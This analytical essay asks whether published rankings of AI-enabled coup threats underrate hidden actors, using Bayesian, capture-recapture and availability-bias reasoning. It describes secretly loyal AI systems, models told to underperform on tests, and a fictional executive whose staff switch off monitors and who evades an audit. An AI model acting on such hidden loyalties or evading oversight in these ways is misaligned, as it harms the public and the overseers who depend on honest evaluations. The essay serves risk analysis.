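# Hidden and Low-Visibility Actors in Rankings of AI Power-Concentration Threats

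## Who the published lists name, and three ways to be hidden

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group that relies on advanced AI. The idea builds on two older kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to push out a government. In an executive coup, a legitimate head of state weakens the courts, legislature and other checks on his power until nobody can remove him. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains both in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* and offers Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup from start to finish. Both kinds have so far needed many willing people, and part of the worry is that AI systems could replace them.

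Little has been written on AI-driven concentration of power, and *Extreme power concentration*, a career profile from 80,000 Hours, counts only a few dozen people working on it. Researchers who ask who might attempt a coup usually begin with the heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior officers, all of whom are publicly visible. Intelligence agencies, secret factions and employees with privileged access are ranked lower or mentioned in passing. This order may reflect the real danger, or it may reflect how easily outsiders can observe each candidate, in which case the lists underrate the actors who are best at hiding.

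### Scoring a candidate

An analyst can score a candidate under three heads familiar from criminal investigation. Means is the capability to seize power, whether through soldiers and weapons or through control of AI systems that could do similar work. Motive is a reason to do it. Opportunity is an opening to act, such as a national emergency or a spell in which one AI project is far ahead of everyone else. A candidate needs all three, so the natural arithmetic is multiplication:

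P(actor seizes power) = P(motive) × P(opportunity, given motive) × P(means suffice, given both)

In the AXRP interview, Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he calls "very made up". To sketch how he might reach it, he supposes a 40% chance that a company executive decides to do something egregious before anyone has put checks in place, and a 40% chance that the scheme then works technically. These multiply to 16%, which is close enough to 10% for a guess this rough. He then wonders whether the estimate should be higher, because a head of state offers a second route and the probabilities of the two routes add.

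Multiplying factor scores puts actors at a disadvantage when little is known about them. An analyst who enters a low number for a motive or capability only because he has no information about it lowers the whole score, however high the other factors are.

The formula also scores individual candidates, while most lists name categories. Suppose five company heads each have a 1% chance of seizing power, and 5,000 employees with the relevant access each have a 0.001% chance. A list of individuals would rank the heads far higher, since each is a thousand times likelier to seize power than any one employee, but a list of categories would rank the two groups about equally because each group's total is about 5%.

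### What each list ranks

The most influential list is probably the one in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup using AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It bases this mostly on the positions they hold. A head of state can insist, with some legal justification, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. A company head has authority over staff, security rules and computing power, and can demand unrestricted use of the strongest models on grounds of productivity. These arguments concern means and opportunity. The paper has less on motive, though it suggests that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves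 able to, which means they would have no plan for anyone to discover until shortly before they acted.

The same report brings in less visible actors through its discussion of secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately given to an AI system, to advance the interests of one person or group, called the system's principal. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sophisticated secret loyalties from basic backdoors. A backdoored model misbehaves when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work towards its principal's goals across many situations without a trigger, and would conceal that it was doing so. They judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to do this, but might soon. Forethought thinks the most likely principal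 is an executive at a leading AI project, but that someone could also insert a secret loyalty on behalf of a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, gives probabilities for only one candidate, the head of an AI company. Its members' guesses that such a person will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, conditional on avoiding AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control for themselves. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 50% would halve these figures to get an overall probability. The team has in mind something close to a dictator of the world, which is a larger outcome than a coup in one country. It says the probability is higher if a cabal of several people counts too, but not by how much, and it gives no figure for a president, a general or an intelligence chief. The range therefore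 shows that the team takes company heads seriously, but not that it ranks them above other actors.

Banerjee and Aarne rank the actors differently. They consider nation-states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist organisations moderately likely, though they think terrorist organisations have a lower chance of success. An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who may misuse it. Their table of attackers comes closer than anything else in this literature to a score sheet of means, motive and opportunity, with columns for motivation, technical capability, resource constraints, routes of access and consequences if caught. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals for lack of motive, because tampering pays less than ransomware. Their report opens with a scenario in which Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of a coding model so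 that it plants subtle flaws in American software.

Banerjee and Aarne rank people who might tamper with an AI system, and tampering has many uses short of taking over a government. Their ranking therefore doesn't correct Forethought's, even though it moves a spy agency from the margins to first place. The operatives in their scenario want access to banks, military systems and infrastructure. A foreign intelligence service scores so high because it has ample reason to want that access and a record of comparable operations. The ranking doesn't assess whether such a service could install itself as the ruler of the country it has penetrated. Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for particular scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, a point on which they and Forethought agree.

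In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs ask how AI might let a few actors irreversibly disempower most people, through monopolies and control of information as well as coups. They list intelligence services, military leaders and senior officials among the groups that rulers have historically had to keep on their side because those groups could stage a coup. That is a reason to put intelligence services on a list of threats. But Stead and Hobbs also expect AI to weaken such groups by letting a ruler carry out his will without them, which is a reason to leave them off.

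Direct comparisons between actors are rare. The 80,000 Hours profile does not rank actors. It names company leaders, foreign adversaries and parts of the government or military as possible users of secretly loyal systems, and it warns that closer government oversight of companies could make a power grab by officials easier. In the AXRP interview, Davidson compares companies with presidents. He argues that a company has exclusive access to its own best systems by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get it. But a company that wants loyal AI throughout the state must keep the loyalty secret, perhaps for years, because a test invented later could expose an old copy of the model. A president "is doing everything in plain sight" and can claim a legitimate reason at each step. Davidson does not settle which route is more likely, but he thinks countries that are already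 autocratic, such as China and Russia, face a very large risk of a power grab by the executive.

He also names some people whom hardly anyone outside their organisations would recognise. Inside an AI company, he thinks the best-placed plotters would be the staff who handle post-training, the late stage that gives a model its particular personality and goals, ideally in collusion with the colleagues who test for hidden aims. In the armed forces, he points to the people who run procurement and set up the software more than to the commanders. He bases these judgements on means and opportunity and gives no probabilities. Still, they don't quite match a headline list of leaders and senior officers.

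### Three kinds of concealment

"Hidden" can mean several things, and arguments about hidden actors go wrong when they slide from one to another.

In the simplest case, outsiders do not know that the actor exists. A covert faction, meaning a group inside one or more institutions that secretly coordinates towards its own ends, is hidden in this way even if every member has a public job title. One of Forethought's scenarios involves such a faction. A handful of high-ranking officers, cleared to use the most advanced cyber tools, hack the AI system that the military relies on for advice and make it tell all personnel at once that a coup already has broad support. An outside analyst could name the army in advance, and perhaps the officers with clearance, but not the faction.

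Other actors are well known but have secret capabilities. Everyone knows that large states have intelligence services, but outsiders can only estimate what those services can do. Forethought pointed out in April 2025 that no rule then required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally, and that the principal of a secretly loyal model could tell it to underperform on tests. Even a world-famous AI company can therefore have capabilities that nobody outside it can measure. Individuals can also hold a great deal of power without much of a public profile. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong essay (distinct from the similarly titled 80,000 Hours profile), gives the example of a powerful FBI bureaucrat who would struggle to become famous.

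The remaining case is the known person with a secret motive, and the AI Futures Project has written the fullest illustration of it. The head of OpenBrain, a fictional company, is a public figure who briefs government officials every week. In July 2027 he begins to fear that the government will push him aside, and he asks an unmonitored AI model whether it could make the company's other systems loyal to him. In August he tells it to go ahead. He gets the access it needs by inventing a confidential inquiry into insider threats, and a few compliant employees switch off monitors or hand over permissions without learning why. He puts off deciding whether to use what he has built. When rival company heads grow suspicious and demand an audit, the tests find nothing, and the government attributes their complaints to envy.

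Everyone in that story notices the man but misses the plot. Both are visible in Davidson's example of a president who centralises power in public while citing his legal authority. Analysts who put company heads first in the published lists are already assuming a good deal of concealment, because the route they have most in mind involves secret loyalties. Critics are therefore wrong to treat "company heads" and "hidden threats" as opposites and to complain on that basis that the lists ignore hidden threats.

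These kinds can also combine. A secret service may contain a faction that its director doesn't know about. Banerjee and Aarne observe that their insider and nation-state categories overlap whenever a foreign service recruits an employee.

### The underrating charge

A low-visibility actor is one whose existence, means or intentions outside analysts cannot readily observe. The scheming executive fits this definition, but the published rankings already put him at the top, so the charge against them has to concern the others: covert factions, bodies with secret means, and insiders below the top rank. The charge is that, because outsiders cannot observe these actors well, the rankings give them a smaller share of the total risk of an AI-enabled coup than their means, motives and opportunities warrant.

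The lists are biased against low-visibility actors only if they understate the risk from those actors and do so because the actors are hard to see. A list that leaves out foreign intelligence services because it covers only domestic seizures of power is narrow in scope, not biased. The weaker charge is that the lists understate the share of risk from low-visibility actors, and the stronger charge is that they also rank actors in the wrong order. If the true share were 25% and the lists implied 10%, the lists would be badly wrong about the amount but could still be right to put visible leaders first.

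None of the works discussed so far makes this criticism in full, though several come close. Banerjee and Aarne remark that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training, but their actions are less visible within the organisation than an executive's. The AI Futures Project warns readers not to anchor too heavily on its story of a single company head, and Forethought says that its list of paths to a coup is not exhaustive. A handful of works is too few to show that the criticism is new, so for now it is a hypothesis with no known author.

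The charge would be stronger if people outside the obvious offices had led a larger share of past coups than observers at the time expected. It would also be stronger if AI added more to the reach or secrecy of a small unknown group than to that of a president or a company head. The most direct support would be evidence that analysts' scores for an actor changed with the publicity around it while its access and resources stayed the same, because visibility would then be affecting the scores when it should not.

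The charge would also fail if past plotters nearly always held posts that any competent observer was already watching, or if control of the decisive AI systems stays with so few people at the top that everyone else lacks the means to seize power, whatever they secretly want. It would fail too if the lists already include the hidden actors under broader names, as "military officials" includes a secret cell of colonels, because the fault would then lie more in the labels than in the ranking. But a failed search for hidden factions cannot confirm the charge, because the search would also fail if there were no factions to find.

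## What an absence of evidence should do to an actor's score

A search that finds no plot is evidence against one. The more likely the search was to find a plot if one existed, the more it should lower the actor's score. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the reduction.

The calculation needs a base rate, b, and a detection probability, d. The base rate is how often actors of a given kind prepare a power grab, which an analyst estimates before looking at the evidence about any one actor. The detection probability is the chance that an actor preparing a power grab would leave a sign that analysts notice.

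### How silence changes a score

Imagine 1,000 actors, 50 of whom are plotting, so that b is 5%. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured either input for a real candidate. Suppose for now that innocent actors never look suspicious. If analysts watch all 1,000 closely and d is 80%, they notice 40 of the 50 plotters. The other 10 stay silent along with the 950 innocent actors, so the chance that a silent actor is plotting is 10 in 960, or about 1.0%. If the actors are well hidden and d is only 10%, analysts notice 5 plotters and miss 45. The chance that a silent actor is plotting is then 45 in 995, or about 4.5%. In general:

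P(plotting, given no sign) = b(1 − d) / (1 − bd)

The top of the fraction is the share of all actors who plot unnoticed, and the bottom is the share who show no sign for whatever reason. Silence cuts the watched actor's score to about a fifth of its earlier value, but lowers the hidden actor's by only a tenth. If d is zero, silence changes nothing and the score stays at b. A LessWrong post, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, explains that the saying in its title is never exactly true, but gets closer to the truth as the chance of seeing any evidence shrinks. For example, palaeontologists thought the coelacanth had been extinct since the Cretaceous because it was missing from the later fossil record, but a living one turned up near South Africa in 1938.

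Real analysts also see signs that mean nothing. A general dines with old comrades, or a company head restricts access to a new model, and both may have innocent reasons. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that an actor who is not plotting shows a sign anyway. Then:

P(plotting, given no sign) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

P(plotting, given a sign) = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

The table applies both formulas to illustrative numbers, with b at 5% throughout.

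| Actor | d | f | Score after silence | Score after a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely watched | 80% | 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Hidden | 10% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% |
| Closely watched | 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 30% |
| Hidden | 10% | 2% | 4.6% | 21% |
| Hidden | 10% | 10% | 5.0% | 5% |

False alarms have little effect on how much silence should lower an actor's score, but a large effect on how much a sign should raise it. If there are no false alarms, a sign proves that the actor is plotting. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, analysts who watch the 1,000 actors closely flag 40 plotters and 95 innocent actors, so a flagged actor is still probably innocent. In the last row, plotters and innocent actors show signs equally often, so neither a sign nor silence should change the score. Davidson's president who centralises power in plain sight may be close to this case. Outsiders can see everything he does,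 but presidents with no thought of a coup do many of the same things.

Silence should raise a score only if f is larger than d, which would mean that plotters show fewer signs than innocent people do. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested they were saving it for a coordinated blow. The lack of sabotage was at best neutral and more likely a mild sign of innocence. A disciplined saboteur might avoid small acts that could give him away, but someone with no plans for sabotage commits none either.

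### Two scoring errors

Multiplying factor scores penalises little-known actors most heavily when an analyst enters zero for a motive that nobody has observed. Suppose a covert faction has a 20% chance of getting an opening and a 50% chance that its means would then suffice. If outsiders have no way to observe its motive, they learn nothing from not seeing one, so the analyst should keep the probability of a motive at the base rate, here 5%. The product is then 0.5%. If the analyst enters zero instead, the product is zero, and nothing the analyst later learns about the faction's weapons or access can raise it.

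It is also a mistake to treat a lack of evidence as equally reassuring for every actor. An analyst who has found nothing on any candidate might lower all their scores to 1%, which is right for the watched actor in the example but less than a quarter of the correct score for the hidden one.

This mistake can put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose analysts initially put the probability of a plot at 10% for a company head and 5% for a covert faction, and that they would notice 80% of company heads' plots and 10% of covert factions' plots. If they see no sign of either, the probability falls to 2.2% for the company head and 4.5% for the faction, so the faction should rank first. The company head would need to start at about 19% to tie with the faction. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show how the stronger form of the underrating charge could be true, with the order wrong even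 though everyone agrees that company heads are the likelier plotters at the outset.

Fame can therefore be a reason to lower an actor's score. Journalists, rivals, regulators and auditors all watch a famous company head, and if they would probably notice a plot, the fact that they have noticed none is evidence against one. In the original example, a second independent check as good as the first would bring the closely watched actor down from 1.0% to about 0.2%.

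Researchers who still put visible leaders first must believe either that leaders start with a much higher base rate or that outsiders would probably miss a leader's plot. Forethought's work lends some support to both by emphasizing the powers of office and suggesting that many usurpers would be opportunists. The chance of detecting an opportunist's plot, d, is close to zero until shortly before he acts, however many people are watching him. The AI Futures Project's fictional company head is also hard to catch, and survives an audit aimed directly at him. An analyst who bases d on how much press coverage a leader gets will therefore set it too high.

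Additional years of silence should lower a hidden actor's score only if each year brings a new chance to notice something. With an independent 10% chance of detection each year, ten silent years would lower the probability of a hidden actor from 5% to 1.8%. Models of how conspiracies leak rely on this kind of compounding. If the same blind spot hides the plot every year, the years after the first add no evidence.

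### One leader and a thousand insiders

Suppose one leader has a 1% chance of attempting a power grab, and 1,000 insiders have a 0.001% chance each, or about 1% between them. An investigation that clears the leader removes all of the risk he poses, but one that clears an insider removes only a thousandth of the insiders' combined risk, so analysts would have to clear 500 insiders to halve it.

Attempts can fail, however, and insiders may fail much more often than leaders. *Jihadist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) counted 109 jihadist-linked plots to use violence against the US homeland between January 1993 and February 2016, of which 13, or 12%, were completed and successful. If insiders succeeded that rarely, their 1% chance of an attempt would become a 0.12% chance of a seizure of power. A leader with the same 1% chance of an attempt who succeeded half the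 time would have a 0.5% chance of seizing power, about four times that of the whole class of insiders.

Terrorist plots are only a rough guide to coups. Some plots were probably abandoned before anyone noticed them, and counting those would lower the success rate. Tampering with an AI system may have the opposite problem. A successful bombing is obvious, but a secret loyalty could go unnoticed for years, so the known cases of tampering might be mostly failures.

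Adding up the chances also assumes that they are independent. Suppose that an insider could act only if the company's security had a particular flaw, that there is a 0.1% chance of such a flaw, and that each insider would have a 1% chance of exploiting it if it existed. Each insider still has a 0.001% chance overall. But if the flaw exists, at least one of the 1,000 insiders will almost certainly exploit it, so the chance of any attempt is about 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% that addition gives. Similarly, when a plot needs several accomplices, adding up their chances treats five insiders in one plot as five separate threats.

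Both replies mean that a ranking of classes needs estimates of how often their members succeed and how far the members' chances depend on the same conditions, which a head count can't provide. Neither reply shows that leaders should always come first.

### Estimating unseen cases from overlapping lists

The base rate and the detection probability depend partly on cases that nobody has seen. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many there are by comparing incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture or multiple systems estimation. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces the idea to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661.

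Suppose, as an illustration, that a security service has a list of 12 secret factions inside a government and a team of journalists has a list of 10, with 4 names on both. The journalists found 4 of the service's 12 factions, or a third. If they also found a third of all the factions there are, their 10 names imply a total of 30:

total = (first list × second list) / names on both = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

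Together, the lists contain 18 different names, so by this calculation 12 of the 30 factions remain unseen. The two searches therefore had a combined detection probability of 60%.

Governments have used more elaborate versions on real hidden populations. Binette and Steorts report that police, charities and other organisations in Britain had together recorded 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery. From the overlaps among their lists, the Home Office estimated that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 in 2013. Bernard Silverman, the statistician who produced that estimate, later tested how stable it was in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might pick one of those.

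The lists of factions are so short that one doubtful match can change the estimate greatly. Three shared names would imply 40 factions, and five would imply 24. With no shared names, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a faction's chance of being on the other. If the journalists got many of their tips from the security service, the lists might share 8 names. The formula would then give a total of 15, with only 1 faction unseen, but the overlap would be large because the journalists had looked where the service had already looked. If each group avoided the places the other searched, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Some factions are also easier to find than others. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that treating them as equally easy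 to find may bias the total in arbitrary ways.

Any estimate of unseen cases requires an assumption about how they resemble the seen ones, and more data can't remove that requirement. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how much the estimate can depend on that assumption. It reanalyses four lists that together named 4,400 civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Assuming that two of the lists, compiled by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch from refugee interviews, were independent gave an estimate of 9,691 deaths. The original analysis used a more complicated assumption about all four lists, which gave 16,941 deaths from the same data, with a confidence interval from 5,304 to 28,579.

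Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the two organisations interviewed people in similar areas and made no open effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses. They could defend that choice using what they knew about how the interviews took place, but they could not test it on the data. They recommend giving no estimate when analysts can't justify any such assumption. Newer techniques still need an assumption of this kind. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies machine learning to deaths in Gaza and relies on the same kind of assumption as the original Kosovo analysis.

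Capture-recapture can account for factions that happened to escape notice this time, but not for actors who could never appear on any list. If there were 20 more factions, so well hidden that neither the service nor the journalists could ever find them, the lists would still have 12 and 10 names with 4 in common. The estimate would still be 30, although the true number would now be 50. This limit matters because the charge against the rankings is mostly about the best-hidden actors.

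Another weakness of lists of suspected plotters is that some people on them are innocent. If the service and the journalists have both heard the same false rumour, the shared name counts as a confirmed match. Two agencies with overlapping suspicions can then produce a precise-looking estimate of how many people look suspicious, which has little bearing on how many are plotting.

### Estimating undetected plots from how long they last

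Edward Kaplan, a management scientist at Yale, approached the problem through time. Kaplan (2010), in *Terror Queues*, treated terrorist plots as customers in a queue and undercover agents as the staff who serve them, except that the staff must find these customers first. A plot leaves the undetected group when agents discover it or when the terrorists carry out their attack. If plots start at a steady rate, then on average:

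undetected plots = new plots per year × average years undetected

In Kaplan's main numerical example, 100 plots start each year and each would take an average of one year to reach an attack. With no agents, 100 undetected plots are in progress at any time. Kaplan then adds 30 agents, about half of whom are free to search while the rest are working on plots they have already infiltrated. Plots now go undetected for an average of 0.4 years, so 40 are undetected at any time, and the agents stop 60% of all plots before an attack.

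Kaplan also applied the model to suicide bombings in Israel between 2000 and 2007, when there were on average 19 successful attacks and 66 foiled ones a year. He assumed that a plot left alone would take three months on average, so each undetected plot turns into an attack at a rate of four a year. Nineteen attacks a year therefore imply 19 / 4, or 4.75, undetected plots at any time. Since 85 plots started each year (19 plus 66), the average plot stayed undetected for about 20 days. Kaplan offered this only as an illustration, because the details of counterterrorist operations are secret. Assuming six months instead of three would double the estimate to 9.5 undetected plots.

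The number of warning signs found for an actor depends partly on how hard people have looked, so it is a flawed way to compare actors. In 2007 the British security service MI5 said that it was monitoring about 2,000 al-Qaeda supporters, and Kaplan pointed out that the number of people under watch depends on how many agents are available to watch them. Similarly, a company that attracts hundreds of reporters will be the subject of more reported suspicions than an agency that lets none in.

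False alarms make the problem worse. In a version of the Israeli example, Kaplan assumed that only a tenth of the plots that agents pursued were real. Of 50 hypothetical teams, about 37 were busy with false leads and only 4 with real plots. Even if the number of busy teams were two standard deviations from the average, the estimate of real plots would change by only about one.

Two years later, for *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), Kaplan used court records and press reports to identify 35 plots between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011, and he could date the start of 30. Those 30 plots occurred at a rate of 3.06 a year and lasted an average of 270 days, or 0.74 years. Multiplying the two gives 2.26 plots in progress at any time, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.42 to 3.6. Allowing for the five undated plots raises the estimate to 2.64.

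These figures cover all plots in progress, including some that informants had already penetrated, so not all of the counted plots were undetected. But Kaplan left out plots that collapsed without outside intervention, and their number is unknown.

Multiplying the rate at which plots start by how long they stay hidden gives hidden actors more weight than a count of new plots would. Suppose two kinds of plot each start once a year, but one kind stays undetected for a month and the other for two years. At any moment, undetected plots of the second kind will outnumber those of the first by 24 to 1 on average. An analyst who knows only that the two kinds start equally often would badly misjudge how many of each are currently undetected. The two kinds may still pose the same danger over a decade if they succeed equally often, since the slower plots are more numerous at any moment only because they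 take longer.

Kaplan's model works best when conditions are stable. He ran a simulation in which the number of new plots suddenly rose from 100 to 150 a year without the intelligence agency knowing. After a year the agency's estimate averaged 56 undetected plots, while the true average was 64.5. If AI makes plots quicker to start or easier to conceal, an estimate based on past years would also be too low.

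The model can't be calibrated for AI-enabled coups. Kaplan could count bombings and arrests, but nobody knows of an AI-enabled coup that has succeeded or that the authorities have foiled. A record of zero cases still puts a ceiling on the rate. Cook (2011) explains the rule of three, under which the usual 95% ceiling is three divided by the number of trials.

If ten AI companies are observed for three years and no attempt to seize power is seen, the result is a clean record of 30 company-years. If observers would never miss an attempt, that record caps the rate of attempts at about 10% per company per year. If they would notice only one attempt in ten, the cap rises to nearly 100%, so the record rules out almost nothing. An analyst then has to take the base rate from ordinary coups or from judgement.

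## Availability bias and the categories a list leaves out

Availability bias is the tendency to judge something more likely when examples of it are easy to recall. An analyst who has to guess a base rate will probably start from whatever examples come to mind. If presidents and company heads are easier to think of than procurement officers and spies, the analyst could rank them higher even if they plotted no more often.

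### From ease of recall to a probability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. Someone who wants to know how common divorce is in his town thinks of divorced acquaintances, and if several come to mind quickly, he concludes that it is common. People can also estimate how easily they could recall examples without recalling them all. In one experiment, people had seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers that people actually named.

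The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes something easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference. Spellman's *Individual Reasoning* (2011), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, makes the same point with countries. The eight that begin with I come to mind easily, partly because of news from Iraq, Iran and Israel, but more countries begin with N or with P (nine each).

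The experiment closest to a ranking of power-seekers tested the effect of fame. Volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. The famous names were men's in some recordings and women's in others. Of 99 people asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the more famous one. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

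The researchers could look up the correct answers to all these questions. For events that seem unique, as an AI-enabled coup does, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge probability by how easily they can imagine a plausible story leading to the event. They also suggested that people consider only the simplest stories, and that one compelling story makes others harder to imagine. They did not test these ideas in the paper. If they are right, a president ordering the army to keep him in office will seem more likely than a plot that needs a procurement officer, a compromised supplier and a software update. The AI Futures Project's detailed story of a scheming company head could also make other stories harder to imagine.

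But hidden actors can be vivid too. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that an accidental nuclear war seems likelier to many people just after they have watched a film about one. Thrillers about rogue spies could likewise make intelligence agencies seem more of a threat. Availability bias can therefore raise or lower a hidden actor's score, so correcting for it may not always move such actors up the ranking.

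### Judged and reported causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgements with mortality statistics for 41 causes of death in the United States. In the study, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters picked the more likely cause of death in each of 106 pairs. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but only 42% of the students picked asthma.

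When people in a later experiment estimated the number of deaths directly, they tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. If analysts make the same error with power-seekers, they will give the least likely candidates too much probability. That would work against the charge that rankings underrate hidden actors, at least for those who are unlikely to seize power. Telling people about the sources of error and asking them to avoid these did not improve their judgements.

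To see where the errors might come from, Lichtenstein and colleagues examined 184 days of a local newspaper. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides and gave them 15 times as much space. The researchers thought such coverage might help explain why people overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated less dramatic ones.

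Many later writers treated this explanation as settled. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, went through 816 articles and found only two, one with German data and one with Swiss data, that had measured both media coverage and people's judgements for enough of the same causes of death. He reanalysed them together with the American data and found that the media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's judgements followed that pattern only in the American data. Across the three datasets, he found moderate evidence that people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes in the same way.

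Participants' estimates correlated much more strongly with the cases they could recall among friends, relatives and acquaintances than with media coverage. Pachur concluded that people may discount examples they know only from the media. His measure compared rank orders, so it could have missed smaller distortions, but the result still weakens the idea that analysts simply copy the emphasis of the news.

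Almost everyone knows someone who has had a stroke, but very few people know anyone who has plotted to overthrow a government. Analysts judging the likelihood of coups may therefore have nothing better than news and published scenarios to rely on. Personal acquaintance can also mislead them. A researcher who knows many employees of AI companies but no intelligence officers will find it easier to imagine a plot inside a company than one inside an intelligence agency.

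### What people do with a shortened list

Some candidates get no score because they are not on the list. Their share of the probability should go to the residual category, "all others". In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people put it there.

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, to estimate the risks of complex systems. The one in these experiments showed why a car might not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Most branches listed more specific causes. People who saw the full tree divided 100 imaginary failures among the seven branches. Others did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches.

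If people noticed what was missing, they would move all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". Those who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in that category and 39 in the starting system, ignition and vandalism together. People who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have put about 47 failures under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. Most of the remaining 33 went to the branches they could see, with the battery rising from 26 failures to 43 and the fuel system from 19 to 31. People who saw a different short tree, without the battery, fuel and other engine branches, should have put 61 failures under "all other problems" but put 23 there.

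The researchers repeated the test with experienced garage mechanics, who should have noticed the missing causes. The mechanics did better than the students but still put only about 22 failures in the residual category when the full tree implied 44. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) presented this result to CIA analysts as a warning about missing evidence. Analysts of AI-enabled coups are arguably in a worse position than the mechanics, because none of them has seen a case.

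Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. The first was availability, meaning that people may not think of causes they haven't been shown. The second was ambiguity. If the branch names are vague, people may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as by counting a faulty starter motor as an engine problem. The third was credibility, since people may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes.

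Of these explanations, only a failure to think of the missing actors is availability bias, and each has different consequences for a list of power-seekers. If a reader counts a missing actor under a broader entry that is still on the list, nobody has neglected that actor. If a reader trusts the list because specialists wrote it, the specialists can correct this by saying clearly how much they think they have left out.

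The experiments also can't show how often cars fail for each reason. The figure of 47 comes from the judgements of people who saw the full tree, and they may have overestimated the three extra branches because the diagram drew attention to them. The experiments show that people give inconsistent answers to the same question depending on which branches they see, but they don't establish that the longer list gives the better answer.

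### Applying the result to power-seekers

Suppose an analyst with a long list divides 100 future AI-enabled coups by likely leader: 35 company heads, 25 heads of state, 15 senior officers, 8 intelligence services, 6 covert factions, 6 insiders below the top rank, and 5 others. These numbers are illustrative. On a shorter list with only the first three groups and "all others," the last category should get 25 coups.

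If the analyst neglected the missing actors as much as the students did, he would assign them only about 7 coups. If he neglected them as much as the mechanics did, he would assign them about 12. The visible leaders' share would rise from 75 to 93 or 88, although he had learned nothing new about them. Company heads would still come first, so in this example the short list distorts the shares but not the order. It could have the wrong group first only if one of the missing groups belonged at the top.

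None of the studies in this section asked anyone to rank AI power-seekers, so the size of any such effect is unknown, and the published lists offer little to check it against. Forethought's main list has no percentages and no category for other actors, so nobody can calculate how much its writers underestimated the actors it leaves out. The risk of underestimating them is greater for a reader who divides 100% among the list's three groups.

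### What splitting a category does

Giving hidden actors their own entries could correct the omission, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people would then give them more weight. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people assigned more failures in total to the two branches than to the single one. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. An analyst who wants hidden actors to get more weight would therefore do better to list them in several rows than to describe them at length in one.

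Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When people compare two hypotheses, A and B, their judgement follows this formula:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

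If an analyst splits A into parts A1 and A2, the support for the parts is at least as great as the support for the whole:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

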